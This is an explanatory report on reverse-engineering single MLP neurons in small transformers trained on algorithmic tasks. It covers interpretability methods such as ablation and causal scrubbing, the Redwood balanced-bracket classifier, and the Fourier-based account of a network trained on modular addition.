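# Reverse-engineering single MLP neurons in transformers trained on algorithmic tasks

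## What an MLP neuron is and how its role can be found

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Training adjusts a network's numerical weights until its outputs are right, but nobody writes the procedure it follows, so researchers try to recover one from the weights. One branch of the field studies single neurons. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on tasks with answers that anyone can check: whether a string of brackets balances, what two numbers add up to on a scale that wraps around like a clock, which of two labels a hidden rule assigns, and which moves are legal in the board game Othello. They or later researchers then tried to work out what particular neurons in these networks compute and to test their explanations.

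### The parts of a transformer

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens. In a language model, these are words or pieces of words; in the tasks above, they are brackets, numbers or moves. The network looks up each token in a learned table to get a vector, a list of numbers, which becomes the starting value of a running vector for that position in the sequence. Every layer computes something from the running vectors and adds the result back to them. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Layers affect one another only through what they read from it and write to it. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

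Attention layers move information between positions, using several heads that work in parallel. For each position, a head computes weights, summing to one, over the positions available to it (in a language model, the current position and those before it). The head applies a learned linear map to the vectors at those positions and adds their weighted sum to the residual stream at the position it is computing for. So after attention, the vector at the last token of "3 + 5 =" can hold information about both the 3 and the 5, which a later layer needs to compute the answer.

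The MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron; many papers call it the feed-forward layer) works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the residual stream has dimensions, and its output is a sum over them:

$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_{i} a_i(x)\,w^{\text{out}}_i,\qquad a_i(x)=\sigma\left(w^{\text{in}}_i\cdot x+b_i\right)$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream vector at the position. The vector $w^{\text{in}}_i$ holds neuron $i$'s input weights, and its dot product with $x$ is large when $x$ points the same way. The bias $b_i$ is a constant that shifts the threshold. The function $\sigma$ is the nonlinearity. In the simplest case it is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, but many language models use a smoothed version. The result, $a_i(x)$, is the neuron's activation. The layer multiplies it by the neuron's vector of output weights,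 $w^{\text{out}}_i$, and adds the product to the residual stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give this equation without the bias, along with a common interpretation in which the input weights detect a pattern and the output weights are what the neuron contributes when the pattern is there.

At the end, the network takes the dot product of the final vector with one learned direction $u_t$ for each possible answer $t$. These scores are the logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. Since the final vector is a sum of everything that the layers have added, each logit is a sum too, and neuron $i$'s own share of the logit for answer $t$ is $a_i(x)\,(w^{\text{out}}_i\cdot u_t)$. The part in brackets does not depend on the input. If one works it out for every neuron and every answer, the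 result is a matrix, the neuron-logit map. (Most transformers also rescale the vector before each layer and before the logits. Analysts usually treat that as a fixed factor on any given input.)

### Two neurons that compute "exactly one"

A network small enough to check by hand shows what it means for a neuron to have a role. It takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 only when exactly one of them is 1, a function called XOR. It has two neurons, A = ReLU(x1 + x2) and B = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), and its output is A − 2B. Cinar and Gaussier (2017) reproduce this standard solution in their lecture slides, taking it from the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville.

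| x1, x2 | A | B | Output, A − 2B | Output without B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Neuron A counts how many inputs are 1. Neuron B is active only when both inputs are 1, and its output weight is −2, so it subtracts 2 from A's count and makes the answer 0. Removing B changes the answer for (1,1) from 0 to 2 and leaves the other three answers unchanged. This account of B is about as good as an account of a neuron gets, because it covers when B is active, what it does to the output, and what goes wrong without it.

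B detects "both" only because the inputs are 0 or 1. It is also active on the input (2,0), because it computes how far the sum of the inputs exceeds 1. B also can't be deduced from the network's behaviour alone. A network that adds ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1) gives the same four answers, but none of its neurons detects "both".

### Why a single neuron is a natural unit, and why it may not be

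If an MLP had no nonlinearity, only one linear map into the neurons and another out, one could rotate the activation vector by any angle, build the reverse rotation into the second map, and leave every output unchanged. The individual neurons would then be an arbitrary choice of axes. A ReLU between the two maps makes the choice of axes matter, because rotating before the ReLU and rotating back afterward can change the result. For example, ReLU turns the pair of values (1, −1) into (1, 0). If (1, −1) is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes roughly (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis, and it gives some reason to expect training to align meaningful properties with single neurons.

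The residual stream should have no privileged basis, because the layers read from it and write to it through linear maps that could absorb any rotation. However, *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, a study from Anthropic, found that the stream's coordinates do stand out in practice. It tentatively attributed this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which normalises each dimension separately.

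A privileged basis makes it plausible, but not certain, that features align with individual neurons. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features of the input, while a monosemantic neuron responds to one. The standard example is a neuron in an image network that was active for cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws. The problem looks more severe in language models. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, Geva and colleagues found in 2020 that the neurons they examined in a small language model responded to an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns each. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of seven models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, describes many early-layer neurons that are active for large collections of unrelated word sequences, so a feature shows up only in a combination of several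 neurons.

The leading explanation is superposition, the storing of more features than a layer has neurons or dimensions. It depends on features being rare. Suppose a single number h stores two features as h = f1 − f2. ReLU(h) recovers the first and ReLU(−h) the second, without error, as long as at most one is present. When both are present at equal strength, they cancel and the network loses both. But if each appears independently on one input in a hundred, both are present on only one in ten thousand, which may be an acceptable error rate for saving a dimension. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were always present, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the networks stored more of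 them, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

If a network relies heavily on superposition, storing more features than it has neurons, the neuron-by-neuron approach fails. A neuron that helps store ten features has no single role to find, and describing neurons one at a time will miss a feature spread thinly over fifty of them. How often superposition occurs is still an open question. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. It points out that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since other work has produced them in networks with enough neurons for every feature. It is also possible, and harder to rule out, that some neurons respond to one coherent property that people have no name for.

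### Ways of finding a role

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) recommend explaining both what activates a neuron and what effects its activation has. They also complain that the field has too often presented hypotheses about components as findings. The usual methods differ in which of the two parts they explain and in how they can mislead. The small network above shows most of the ways they can mislead.

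If the task is small enough, one can run the network on every possible input and record the neuron's activation each time, as in column B of the table. For a task with two numbers below 100, this gives a grid of 10,000 cells, which fits in one picture where stripes or blocks are easy to see. The method quickly becomes impractical for larger tasks, since there are about a trillion bracket strings of length 40. Even a complete map doesn't show how later parts of the network use the activation, and its pattern can fit more than one rule. For example, column B fits either "both" or "the sum exceeds 1".

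For larger tasks, researchers list the inputs on which the neuron is most active and look for what they have in common. This method can mislead even in the small network. A and B are both most active at (1,1), so both look like detectors of "both", although A is a counter. Sharkey and colleagues collect worse cases. In work by Bolukbasi and colleagues on the language model BERT, people interpreted the same direction in the model's activation space very differently depending on which dataset its strongest examples came from. Researchers have also found convincing themes in the strongest inputs of randomly chosen directions, so a convincing theme is weak evidence that a direction is a real unit.

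Another approach is to examine the weights without running any inputs. A and B have the same input weights, (1, 1), and differ only in the bias, so the input weights alone cannot distinguish a counter from an "and". In a transformer, a neuron also has hundreds of input weights with no individual meaning, so researchers can interpret them only by comparing them with directions whose meaning is already known. In the first layer, these can be the token vectors. In later layers, researchers often get them from linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the residual stream to predict some property, such as whether a board square is empty. The probe's weights give the direction for that property, and a neuron with input weights close to that direction presumably reads the property. But a probe picks up whatever correlates with the property, which may not be what the network uses. A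 neuron may also mostly read something for which nobody has trained a probe, and researchers could then mistake its small overlap with the known directions for its whole role.

On the output side, the equivalent method is direct logit attribution, which looks up the neuron's entries in the neuron-logit map. B's entry is −2, so it lowers the answer whenever it is active. In the small network, this is B's entire effect, because nothing comes after it. In a deeper transformer, later layers also use the neuron's output, and the method misses any effect that reaches the answer through them. An early neuron can therefore matter a great deal even if its direct effects look meaningless. Only differences between logits count, because raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged.

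Once there is a hypothesis, the simplest check is to plot the neuron's activations separately for inputs with and without the suspected feature. For B and "both" the groups are {1} and {0, 0, 0}, so the neuron is active only when the feature is present. For A they are {2} and {0, 1, 1}. A threshold at 1.5 would still separate them, but A is also active on inputs that lack the feature, which the list of strongest inputs did not show. The plot requires a program that decides whether the feature is present, which is easy to write for Othello and hard for "sarcastic remark". It can also miss rare features, because a second role that shows up on one input in a million looks like noise or never occurs in the sample. Real neurons seldom separate the groups perfectly, so somebody has to decide how much overlap is too much.

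Unlike the analysis above, ablation intervenes in the network. It replaces the neuron's activation with another value and measures how the answers change. The result depends heavily on the replacement value. Setting B to zero breaks only the answer for (1,1). Setting it to 0.25, its average over the four inputs, changes all four outputs, to −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and anyone who looked only at the average error might conclude that B matters everywhere. Zero works well for B because B is often zero. If a neuron never comes near zero, setting it to zero puts the network in a state that never occurred in training, and the damage may reflect that unfamiliar state more than the neuron's role. The usual remedy is to use the neuron's value on another real input. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) study arithmetic in Llama-3 language models in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant*. To rank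 neurons, they replace a single neuron's activation with its value on a different arithmetic problem. To ablate whole groups, they use averages taken at the same token position over a separate set of problems.

Ablation can also understate a neuron's role. If we split B into two identical neurons, each with output weight −1, removing either one raises the answer for (1,1) only to 1. In larger networks, other components sometimes compensate for the removed neuron, so it appears to do nothing.

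The most demanding test is to replace the neuron with a formula. Replacing B with x1·x2 leaves the network's four answers unchanged, so "both" fully describes B on these inputs. Replacing A with x1 + x2 also leaves them unchanged, which shows that A's ReLU never cuts anything off and that B does all the nonlinear work. The other methods missed this. With real neurons the formula fits imperfectly, so researchers report the variance explained, which is the share of the activation's variation that the formula reproduces. A formula that explains 90% of the variance can still miss something important if the other 10% encodes a second feature. If the network barely uses a neuron, even a bad formula will have little effect on its answers, so the result means little without a comparison to plain ablation. Causal scrubbing, which this report introduces with the bracket classifier, uses substitution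 to test a whole explanation at once.

Each method misses different things, so the strongest cases for a neuron's role combine several methods. Work on image networks provides an example to follow. Cammarata and colleagues wrote two papers on a handful of curve-detecting neurons and gathered seven separate lines of evidence, including handcrafted replacements for the neurons.

### The state of knowledge around 2022, and the turn to algorithmic tasks

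Nothing comparable existed for transformers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues got their 2021 results from transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers. They left out the MLPs, which hold two-thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer, because they had made much less progress in understanding them. They thought the clearest way forward needed individually interpretable neurons, and they had found few.

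Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, called the failure to understand MLP layers "a major blocker" and tried changing the network instead of the method of analysis. They replaced the usual nonlinearity with one in which large activations suppress small ones, so that the four activations (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). In blinded trials, people could quickly think of a clear hypothesis for 60% of the neurons, against 35% in ordinary models, but nobody had put each hypothesis through tests like those above. On its own, the change made models perform like ordinary ones 30 to 50% smaller, as one would expect if ordinary models gain a good deal from superposition. An additional normalisation step restored the performance, though the researchers suspected that it did so partly by letting superposed features through in the small activations.

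Little progress had been made by February 2023, when Chris Olah added an update to the 2021 paper, which he had co-written. He still called the lack of traction on MLP layers its biggest weakness. The advances listed in the update included a single interpretable neuron, for the word "an", that other researchers had found. Neel Nanda, another co-author, said at about the same time that he knew of no well-understood circuit (a set of components that together produce some behaviour) involving a transformer's MLP layers, except possibly his own on modular addition.

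It is no coincidence that the possible exception was an algorithmic task, because explanations are easier to check on such tasks. The right answer for every input is known, so a researcher can tell an error in the network from an error in the explanation. There are often few enough inputs to test every one. When there are too many, as in Othello, a few lines of code can label any suspected feature across as many examples as needed. Ordinary text has no list of correct next words, and a human or another model usually has to judge whether a suspected feature is present.

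This convenience may come from the toy setting. Sharkey and colleagues warn that focusing on small models risks rewarding methods that will not carry over to the systems people worry about. One concern is superposition, where features share neurons. A network that has several hundred neurons and needs only a few dozen features is under little pressure to do this, so its neurons may be readable for a reason that does not hold in a language model.

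## Balanced brackets: testing a proportion against a threshold

A string of brackets is balanced if each opening bracket pairs with a later closing bracket and no bracket is left unpaired. For example, (()) is balanced and )( is not, although both contain equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A transformer generally can't tell whether a string is balanced from a single bracket, so it has to move information between positions and compute the answer from it.

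Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) proposes a test for explanations of neural networks and applies it to a small transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The researchers had already worked out an explanation of this network by hand and wanted to know how good it was. The network has three layers, each with two attention heads followed by an MLP. A start token sits at position 0, the brackets follow from position 1, and the final vector at position 0 gives the logits for "balanced" and "unbalanced". Heads can attend in both directions. The researchers tested their explanation only on randomly generated strings, 26% of them balanced, which the network classifies correctly 99.99% of the time. They left out the deliberately tricky strings that were also in its training data, because the network is less reliable on them and unreliable behaviour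 is harder to explain.

### A count that comes out as an average

The textbook method goes along the string, adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket. The string is balanced if the total never falls below zero and ends at zero. Going from right to left works equally well with the signs reversed, and the researchers think this network does that. They also think it tracks a proportion instead of a total. For each position $i$, let $p_i$ be the share of opening brackets among all the brackets from position $i$ to the end of the string. A balanced string has to pass two tests:

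- **Equal count:** $p_1 = 0.5$, so the whole string has as many opening as closing brackets.
- **Horizon:** $p_i \le 0.5$ at every position. If some $p_i$ is higher, the rest of the string has more opening than closing brackets, and at least one of them never closes. (One sentence of the researchers' description has this inequality the wrong way round.)

| String | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | Equal count | Horizon |
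|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | passes | passes |
|)( | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | passes | fails |
|)) | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | fails | passes |

In `)(`, the last bracket is an opening bracket with nothing after it, so $p_4$ is 1 and the horizon test fails there, even though the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets.

A transformer can easily compute the proportion of opening brackets because a head's attention weights always sum to one. A head that attends equally to every bracket in a stretch of the string therefore computes an average, which doesn't depend on the stretch's length. The length doesn't matter here, since equal numbers of opening and closing brackets always give a proportion of 0.5. However, longer stretches require a more precise comparison with 0.5. One surplus opening bracket gives a proportion of 2/3 in a stretch of three brackets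 but only 20/39, about 0.513, in a stretch of 39.

The researchers found that head 0.0 (layer 0, head 0) does the averaging. At an opening bracket, it attends roughly evenly to that bracket and everything to its right, whichever way the other brackets face. The contributions from opening and closing brackets point in almost exactly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.995. Their average therefore falls along a single line in the residual stream, and $p_i$ determines where. The researchers showed this only for positions that hold an opening bracket, but those are the positions that matter for the horizon test, because the proportion, read from right to left, can rise above 0.5 only at an opening bracket.

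On this account, the MLPs in layers 0 and 1 turn the proportions into yes-or-no results. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 then copy the equal-count result from position 1 to position 0, and head 2.1 checks all positions for a horizon failure and writes the result to position 0.

### How two neurons could make a threshold

Turning a proportion into a yes or no is a job for a nonlinearity, and ReLU neurons can do it in pairs. What follows is an illustration of how this could work. Nobody has found these two neurons in the network. Take

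$$T(p)=\text{ReLU}(p-0.5)-\text{ReLU}(p-0.5128)$$

Both terms are zero for any $p$ up to 0.5. In a stretch of at most 40 brackets, the smallest proportion above 0.5 is 20/39, or 0.51282, which is just past the second threshold. Above that threshold, the two terms rise at the same rate, so their difference stays at 0.0128. $T$ is therefore 0 for every stretch that passes the horizon test and 0.0128 for every stretch that fails, regardless of how far $p$ exceeds 0.5. Output weights of about 78 and −78 would turn these values into 0 and 1. The equal-count test must also detect proportions below 0.5, which $T(p_1)+T(1-p_1)$ does with four neurons.

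The illustration also shows why such neurons would be hard to recognise. Both are active on exactly the failing stretches, so listing the inputs that activate them would not distinguish them, but ablating them has very different effects. Without ReLU(p − 0.5), the signal is negative on nearly every failing stretch, when it should be positive. Without ReLU(p − 0.5128), the signal still has the right sign everywhere but is 39 times as strong for a proportion of 1 as for 20/39. If later layers depend only on whether the signal is above zero, the answers might hardly change, and a researcher could conclude that the neuron does nothing.

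### Causal scrubbing

If head 2.1 really reports only whether a string passes the horizon test, one could replace its output with its output on any other string that has the same horizon result, and the network's answer should stay the same. Causal scrubbing makes every such replacement that an explanation allows, all at once. It works as follows:

1. Write the explanation as a diagram of features, such as "passes the horizon test", and match each feature to a part of the network.
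2. Pick a random reference string. The network's answer will be marked against this string's correct label.
3. For each part in the diagram, pick a random string that agrees with the reference on that part's feature, and use the part's output from that string. For everything the diagram leaves out, use a string picked without any condition.
4. If the diagram also says where a part gets its information, apply the same replacement to that part's inputs, and keep working back toward the tokens.
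5. Compute the network's answer from this patchwork and measure the error. Repeat for many reference strings and average.

Suppose the reference string is `(())`. Head 2.1's output may come from `))`, which passes the horizon test, and the outputs of heads 1.0 and 2.0 may come from `)(`, which has equal counts. Neither string is balanced, but if the explanation is right, the network should still output "balanced". In the most detailed version, a single run could combine pieces from 51 strings.

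The replacement activations always come from real inputs, which avoids the problems with using zeros or averages. Redwood Research argues that "this part of the model doesn't matter" should mean that its activations hold no information relevant to the task. Swapping in the activations from a random string removes that information but keeps the usual spread of values.

### What the scores show

The researchers measured error as log loss, which is near zero when the network gives the right label a high probability and grows quickly when it is confidently wrong. They converted it to a percentage of "loss recovered", where 100% is the original network's loss and 0% is the loss after shuffling its outputs among the strings. The table also includes a row for a program that ignores the string and always gives "balanced" a 26% chance, calculated from the share of balanced strings.

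| Explanation | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 give equal count, head 2.1 gives horizon | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The same, but heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check that the first bracket opens | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| The refined version, with the sources of the heads' information spelled out | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Constant 26% guess | 0.57 | 87% | 74% |
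| Outputs shuffled among strings | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The first score, 88%, is only one point above the 87% that a constant guess gets. The gap in accuracy is larger, at 88% against 74%. Most of the errors were on balanced strings, where the loss was 1.31 against 0.25 on unbalanced ones. The cause was substitution from strings like )(, which have equal counts but begin with a closing bracket. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 treat these as unbalanced, so replacing their outputs on a balanced string with their outputs on one of these misled the network. When the researchers added the check on the first bracket to their hypothesis, the loss on balanced strings fell to 0.65 and the overall score rose to 93%. A string that begins with a closing bracket and has equal counts always fails the horizon test at position 2, so the check is logically redundant, although the network still makes it.

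The rise from 88% to 93% is good evidence that the refined account of the two heads is better, but the 88% alone would not have revealed the gap. Redwood Research lists this as a limitation of the method, because an explanation that names the wrong feature still scores well if that feature nearly always occurs with the right one in the data. The 93% also concerns only what information reaches the output through three heads. The test treats everything before those heads, including all the work of the MLPs, as part of the heads' computation and does not examine it.

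The researchers then specified that heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information from the first bracket and from head 0.0's output at position 1, and the score fell from 93% back to 88%. As a control, they replaced head 0.0's output on this path with its output on a random string and still recovered 84%. The result therefore supports a role for head 0.0, but only four of the 88 points depend on it. In a more convincing experiment, they split head 0.0's output into the value a formula predicts from the proportion of opening brackets and a leftover, then shuffled the leftovers freely among strings. The loss was 0.53, against 0.55 without the split, so the part of the output that the formula doesn't predict seems not to matter here.

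Head 2.1 was harder to explain. To test whether it checks each position separately, the researchers drew its input at every position from a different string, requiring only that the strings agree on the horizon result at that position. The score fell to 77%, with a loss of 3.61 on balanced strings. Head 2.1 reacts to a failure at any position, so one misleading draw out of up to 40 can be enough to make the network output "unbalanced". Some misleading draws came from head 0.0, which also attends a little to the brackets on the left, so a position can pass its own test while its vector carries traces of a failure earlier in the string. When the researchers replaced the plain proportion with a weighted average that includes this leakage, the score rose to 84%.

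Combining the accounts of the equal-count and horizon paths gave 72%. The loss of 1.22 is almost exactly the sum of the losses from testing the two separately, so the errors add up instead of overlapping. It is also more than twice the loss of the constant guess, a comparison the researchers later acknowledged they should have included. They still consider the result meaningful, because the scrubbed network keeps the original's extreme confidence, so each mistake adds a lot to the loss. They expect that rescaling its outputs would easily beat the constant guess, but they reported no test of this. The accuracy of 82%, against 74% for always answering "unbalanced", suggests that the explanation is partly right but leaves out a good deal.

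The explanation has at least one known omission. On about half of the strings that fail only the horizon test, head 2.0 pushes the output toward "unbalanced", although it supposedly tests whether the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal. The researchers had some evidence that head 1.1, which their explanation ignores, detects some horizon failures and passes this information on through position 1.

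One of the researchers later commented that the work mainly contributed negative results about interpretability, which led the group to abandon the subject within months. Another commenter replied that the method had since worked decently on toy models, and that an explanation of modular addition had held up quite well when tested with it.

### How far the evidence reaches into the MLPs

Only two of these experiments single out the MLPs. Both tested the claim that head 2.1 relies only on what attention layer 0 and the MLPs of layers 0 and 1 write at each position, and drew the rest of the head's input from a random string. The score rose from 77% to 84% when the researchers drew the three contributions from separate strings with the same horizon result, and to 81% when they drew all three from one such string. A more specific claim should make the test harder, so they attributed the gains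 to the sampling. When parts of the input come from different strings, a misleading signal in one part tends to be diluted by the others. They concluded that neither gain was legitimate, so these two experiments are not evidence for the explanation.

Even these two experiments treat the MLPs as whole blocks. The researchers noted that causal scrubbing could test claims about which neurons compute the two tests, but did not use it for this. The closest thing to a study of the neurons is an exercise in ARENA, a training course for AI safety researchers. arena-in-12-weeks' *Understanding models trained on small tasks*, an unofficial companion to the course, lists 56 ReLU neurons in each MLP, or 168 in all. It describes neurons that together produce a "threshold-like distinction" between equal and unequal counts, based on plots of their activity against the surplus of opening or closing brackets.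 It also cautions that the plots are correlational and don't establish that the network needs those neurons, and it reports no result from intervening on them. No published work appears to state the role of any one of the 168 neurons and test it by ablation or by substituting a formula. That this network's MLPs apply a threshold is plausible and fits what the heads receive and pass on, but it remains a claim about whole layers.

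### Can one inspect the parts one at a time?

Plotting neurons against a quantity one already expects to find is open to a more general objection. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) argue that examining a transformer's components one at a time can mislead. Their transformers predict the next bracket in strings with several types of bracket and a limit on nesting depth. After `([`, the only legal closing bracket is `]`, so a network's prediction must depend on the last bracket still open. An interpretable attention head would attend to that bracket, and earlier work had reported heads that do. When Wen and colleagues trained many two-layer transformers, the attention patterns varied widely and typically did not focus on that bracket, even in networks with at least 97% accuracy.

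Wen and colleagues explain why mathematically. A matched pair of brackets has no effect on what may legally come later, so the two brackets' contributions to the attention output have to cancel. If they didn't, inserting enough matched pairs would make the leftovers outweigh everything else, and the network could no longer identify the last open bracket. Under fairly mild conditions, this cancellation is necessary and sufficient for perfect prediction at every length. It constrains the attention pattern very little, and even a head that attends equally to every earlier position can satisfy it. In their construction, a six-layer feed-forward network then does the decoding, so someone who looked only at the attention would see no trace of the task. They also prove that one can approximate any transformer by pruning a larger random one, so a single weight matrix may look like noise in a network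 that works.

They add that this doesn't contradict research that aims to understand a particular trained model at the circuit level. The reply fits the Redwood network fairly well. Head 0.0's nearly even attention would mean little by itself. It supports the claim that the head measures the proportion only if the head also writes opposite vectors for the two kinds of bracket, and causal scrubbing tests this combined account by its effect on the output. The neuron plots are more open to the objection. In the illustration above, any two different thresholds between 0.5 and 20/39 would work as well as the ones chosen, and a network could spread the same step over dozens of neurons. A plot that shows activity rising with the surplus of brackets fits all of these arrangements.

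*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a later paper by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, describes a similar circuit in transformers trained on Python code with most of the weights forced to zero, which leaves few connections to trace. One task was to close a list with ] or, if the list was nested, with ]]. In the circuit the paper describes, an attention head in layer 2 averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and the average encodes the nesting depth. Another attention head, in layer 4, applies the threshold by contributing only when the average is high enough. The Redwood network also computes an average and then applies a threshold, but the Redwood researchers attribute the thresholding to MLPs.

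Gao and colleagues could also predict mistakes from their account. Averaging over more text dilutes the signal, so a long nested list should make the network close with a single bracket, and it did. An unmatched [ in a comment above a flat list should raise the average, and it made the network output ]]. These predictions are stronger evidence than a good score on ordinary inputs, because a merely correlated feature would be unlikely to fail in the same places. The simplified circuit leaves out 48 MLP neurons in layer 7 that the full version includes. To check that their circuits were sufficient, the researchers froze everything else at its average value, but they write that full confidence would ultimately require some variant of causal scrubbing.

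## Modular addition: each neuron follows one frequency

Work on the bracket classifier stopped at whole layers, and nobody has shown what its individual neurons do. Researchers got much further with a small transformer trained on modular addition. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) sorted most of its neurons into five groups, fitted a formula to each of those neurons, and then ran the network with the formulas in their place.

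The task is addition modulo 113, in which the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then wrap around, so 70 + 50 gives 7. The network reads two numbers, a and b, followed by an equals sign, where it outputs a logit for each of the 113 possible answers. It has a single layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 ReLU neurons, and a residual stream of 128 dimensions. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs (113 × 113). Such networks first memorise the training pairs and do badly on all others, then, after about 10,000 passes through the data, start to answer nearly all the unseen pairs correctly. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. The paper set out to explain it, but its account of the neurons concerns the network after training.

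The trained network is almost never wrong. Its log loss on unseen pairs is $2.4\times10^{-7}$, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability about one in four million below 1. Guessing evenly among the 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73.

The logits are also very nearly a sum of the neurons' contributions. The residual stream carries the attention layer's output past the MLP to the logits, but setting this bypass to zero leaves the accuracy unchanged and raises the loss only to $9.1\times10^{-7}$. Direct logit attribution therefore captures almost all of the output.

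### Patterns as sums of waves

The analysis relies on the Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Recording one quantity inside the network for each input number $a$ from 0 to 112 gives a list of 113 values. The transform writes this list as a weighted sum of a constant and, for each whole number $k$ from 1 to 56, the waves $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. Both waves complete $k$ cycles over the 113 steps, and $k$ is their frequency. Mixing the cosine and sine of one frequency in different proportions gives the same wave shifted left or right, and the size of the shift is its phase.

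That makes 1 + 56 + 56 = 113 building blocks for 113 values, so every list can be written as a weighted sum of them in exactly one way, and the transform loses no information. Since every list has such a sum, what matters is how many building blocks it needs. A list of random numbers needs all 113 in similar amounts, while a pure wave needs at most two.

Nanda and colleagues applied this to the embeddings, the learned vectors that stand for the numbers 0 to 112. They followed each of the 128 coordinates across the 113 numbers and found noticeable weight at only six of the 56 frequencies. Later parts of the network use five of these: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Balcells (2024) notes in *Grokking Modular Addition*, a notebook that works through the same analysis, that the waves appear only when one follows a single coordinate across all the numbers. Balcells calls this counterintuitive, since one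 would expect to examine all the coordinates of one number.

A quantity that depends on both a and b, such as a neuron's activation, has a 113 by 113 grid of values. Its building blocks are the 12,769 products of a block in a and a block in b. For a given frequency $k$, nine of these involve no other frequency: the constant, $\cos(w_k a)$, $\sin(w_k a)$, $\cos(w_k b)$, $\sin(w_k b)$, and the four products of a wave in a with a wave in b. The paper calls a weighted sum of these nine a degree-2 polynomial of sines and cosines at a single frequency.

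### Adding numbers by adding angles

Waves help with modular addition because angles wrap around in the same way as modular sums. With a modulus of 7, the numbers 0 to 6 can be placed evenly around a circle, so that each step is a seventh of a turn, or 51.4 degrees. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and a full turn leads back to the start. For example, 5 + 4 lands at 463 degrees, the same place as 103 degrees, where the number 2 sits. This also works at frequency 2, where each step is two sevenths of a turn, and at any other whole-number frequency.

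A network has no angles to add, but it can hold the cosine and sine of each angle. Nanda and colleagues propose that theirs works as follows:

1. The embeddings supply $\cos(w_k a)$, $\sin(w_k a)$, $\cos(w_k b)$ and $\sin(w_k b)$ for each of the five frequencies.
2. The attention layer and the MLP turn these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, $w_k(a+b)$. With $\theta$ for the angle of a and $\varphi$ for the angle of b, the identities from school trigonometry are:
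$$\cos(\theta+\varphi)=\cos\theta\cos\varphi-\sin\theta\sin\varphi$$
$$\sin(\theta+\varphi)=\sin\theta\cos\varphi+\cos\theta\sin\varphi$$
3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights compute
$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c))=\cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c)+\sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$$
4. The logit for c is the sum of these scores over the five frequencies.

The score in step 3 is 1 if c is the right answer and lower for every other c, because the angle is a whole number of turns only for the right answer. Step 3 contains multiplications, but $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ are constants for any given c, so the weights can store them. Only step 2 multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, so only step 2 needs a nonlinearity.

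With a = 2, b = 3, modulus 7 and frequency 1, the cosines of the two angles are −0.22 and −0.90, and the sines are 0.97 and 0.43. Step 2 gives a cosine of (−0.22)(−0.90) − (0.97)(0.43) = −0.22 and a sine of −0.97, which are the coordinates of the point for 5. The sine is necessary because 2 and 5 have the same cosine. Step 3 compares this point with all seven candidates, and the table shows the scores for frequencies 1 and 2.

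| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 2 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours, 4 and 6, score 0.62. Adding frequency 2 raises the right answer's score to 2 and lowers the neighbours' scores to 0.40, because the second wave peaks at the right answer and is negative at the neighbours.

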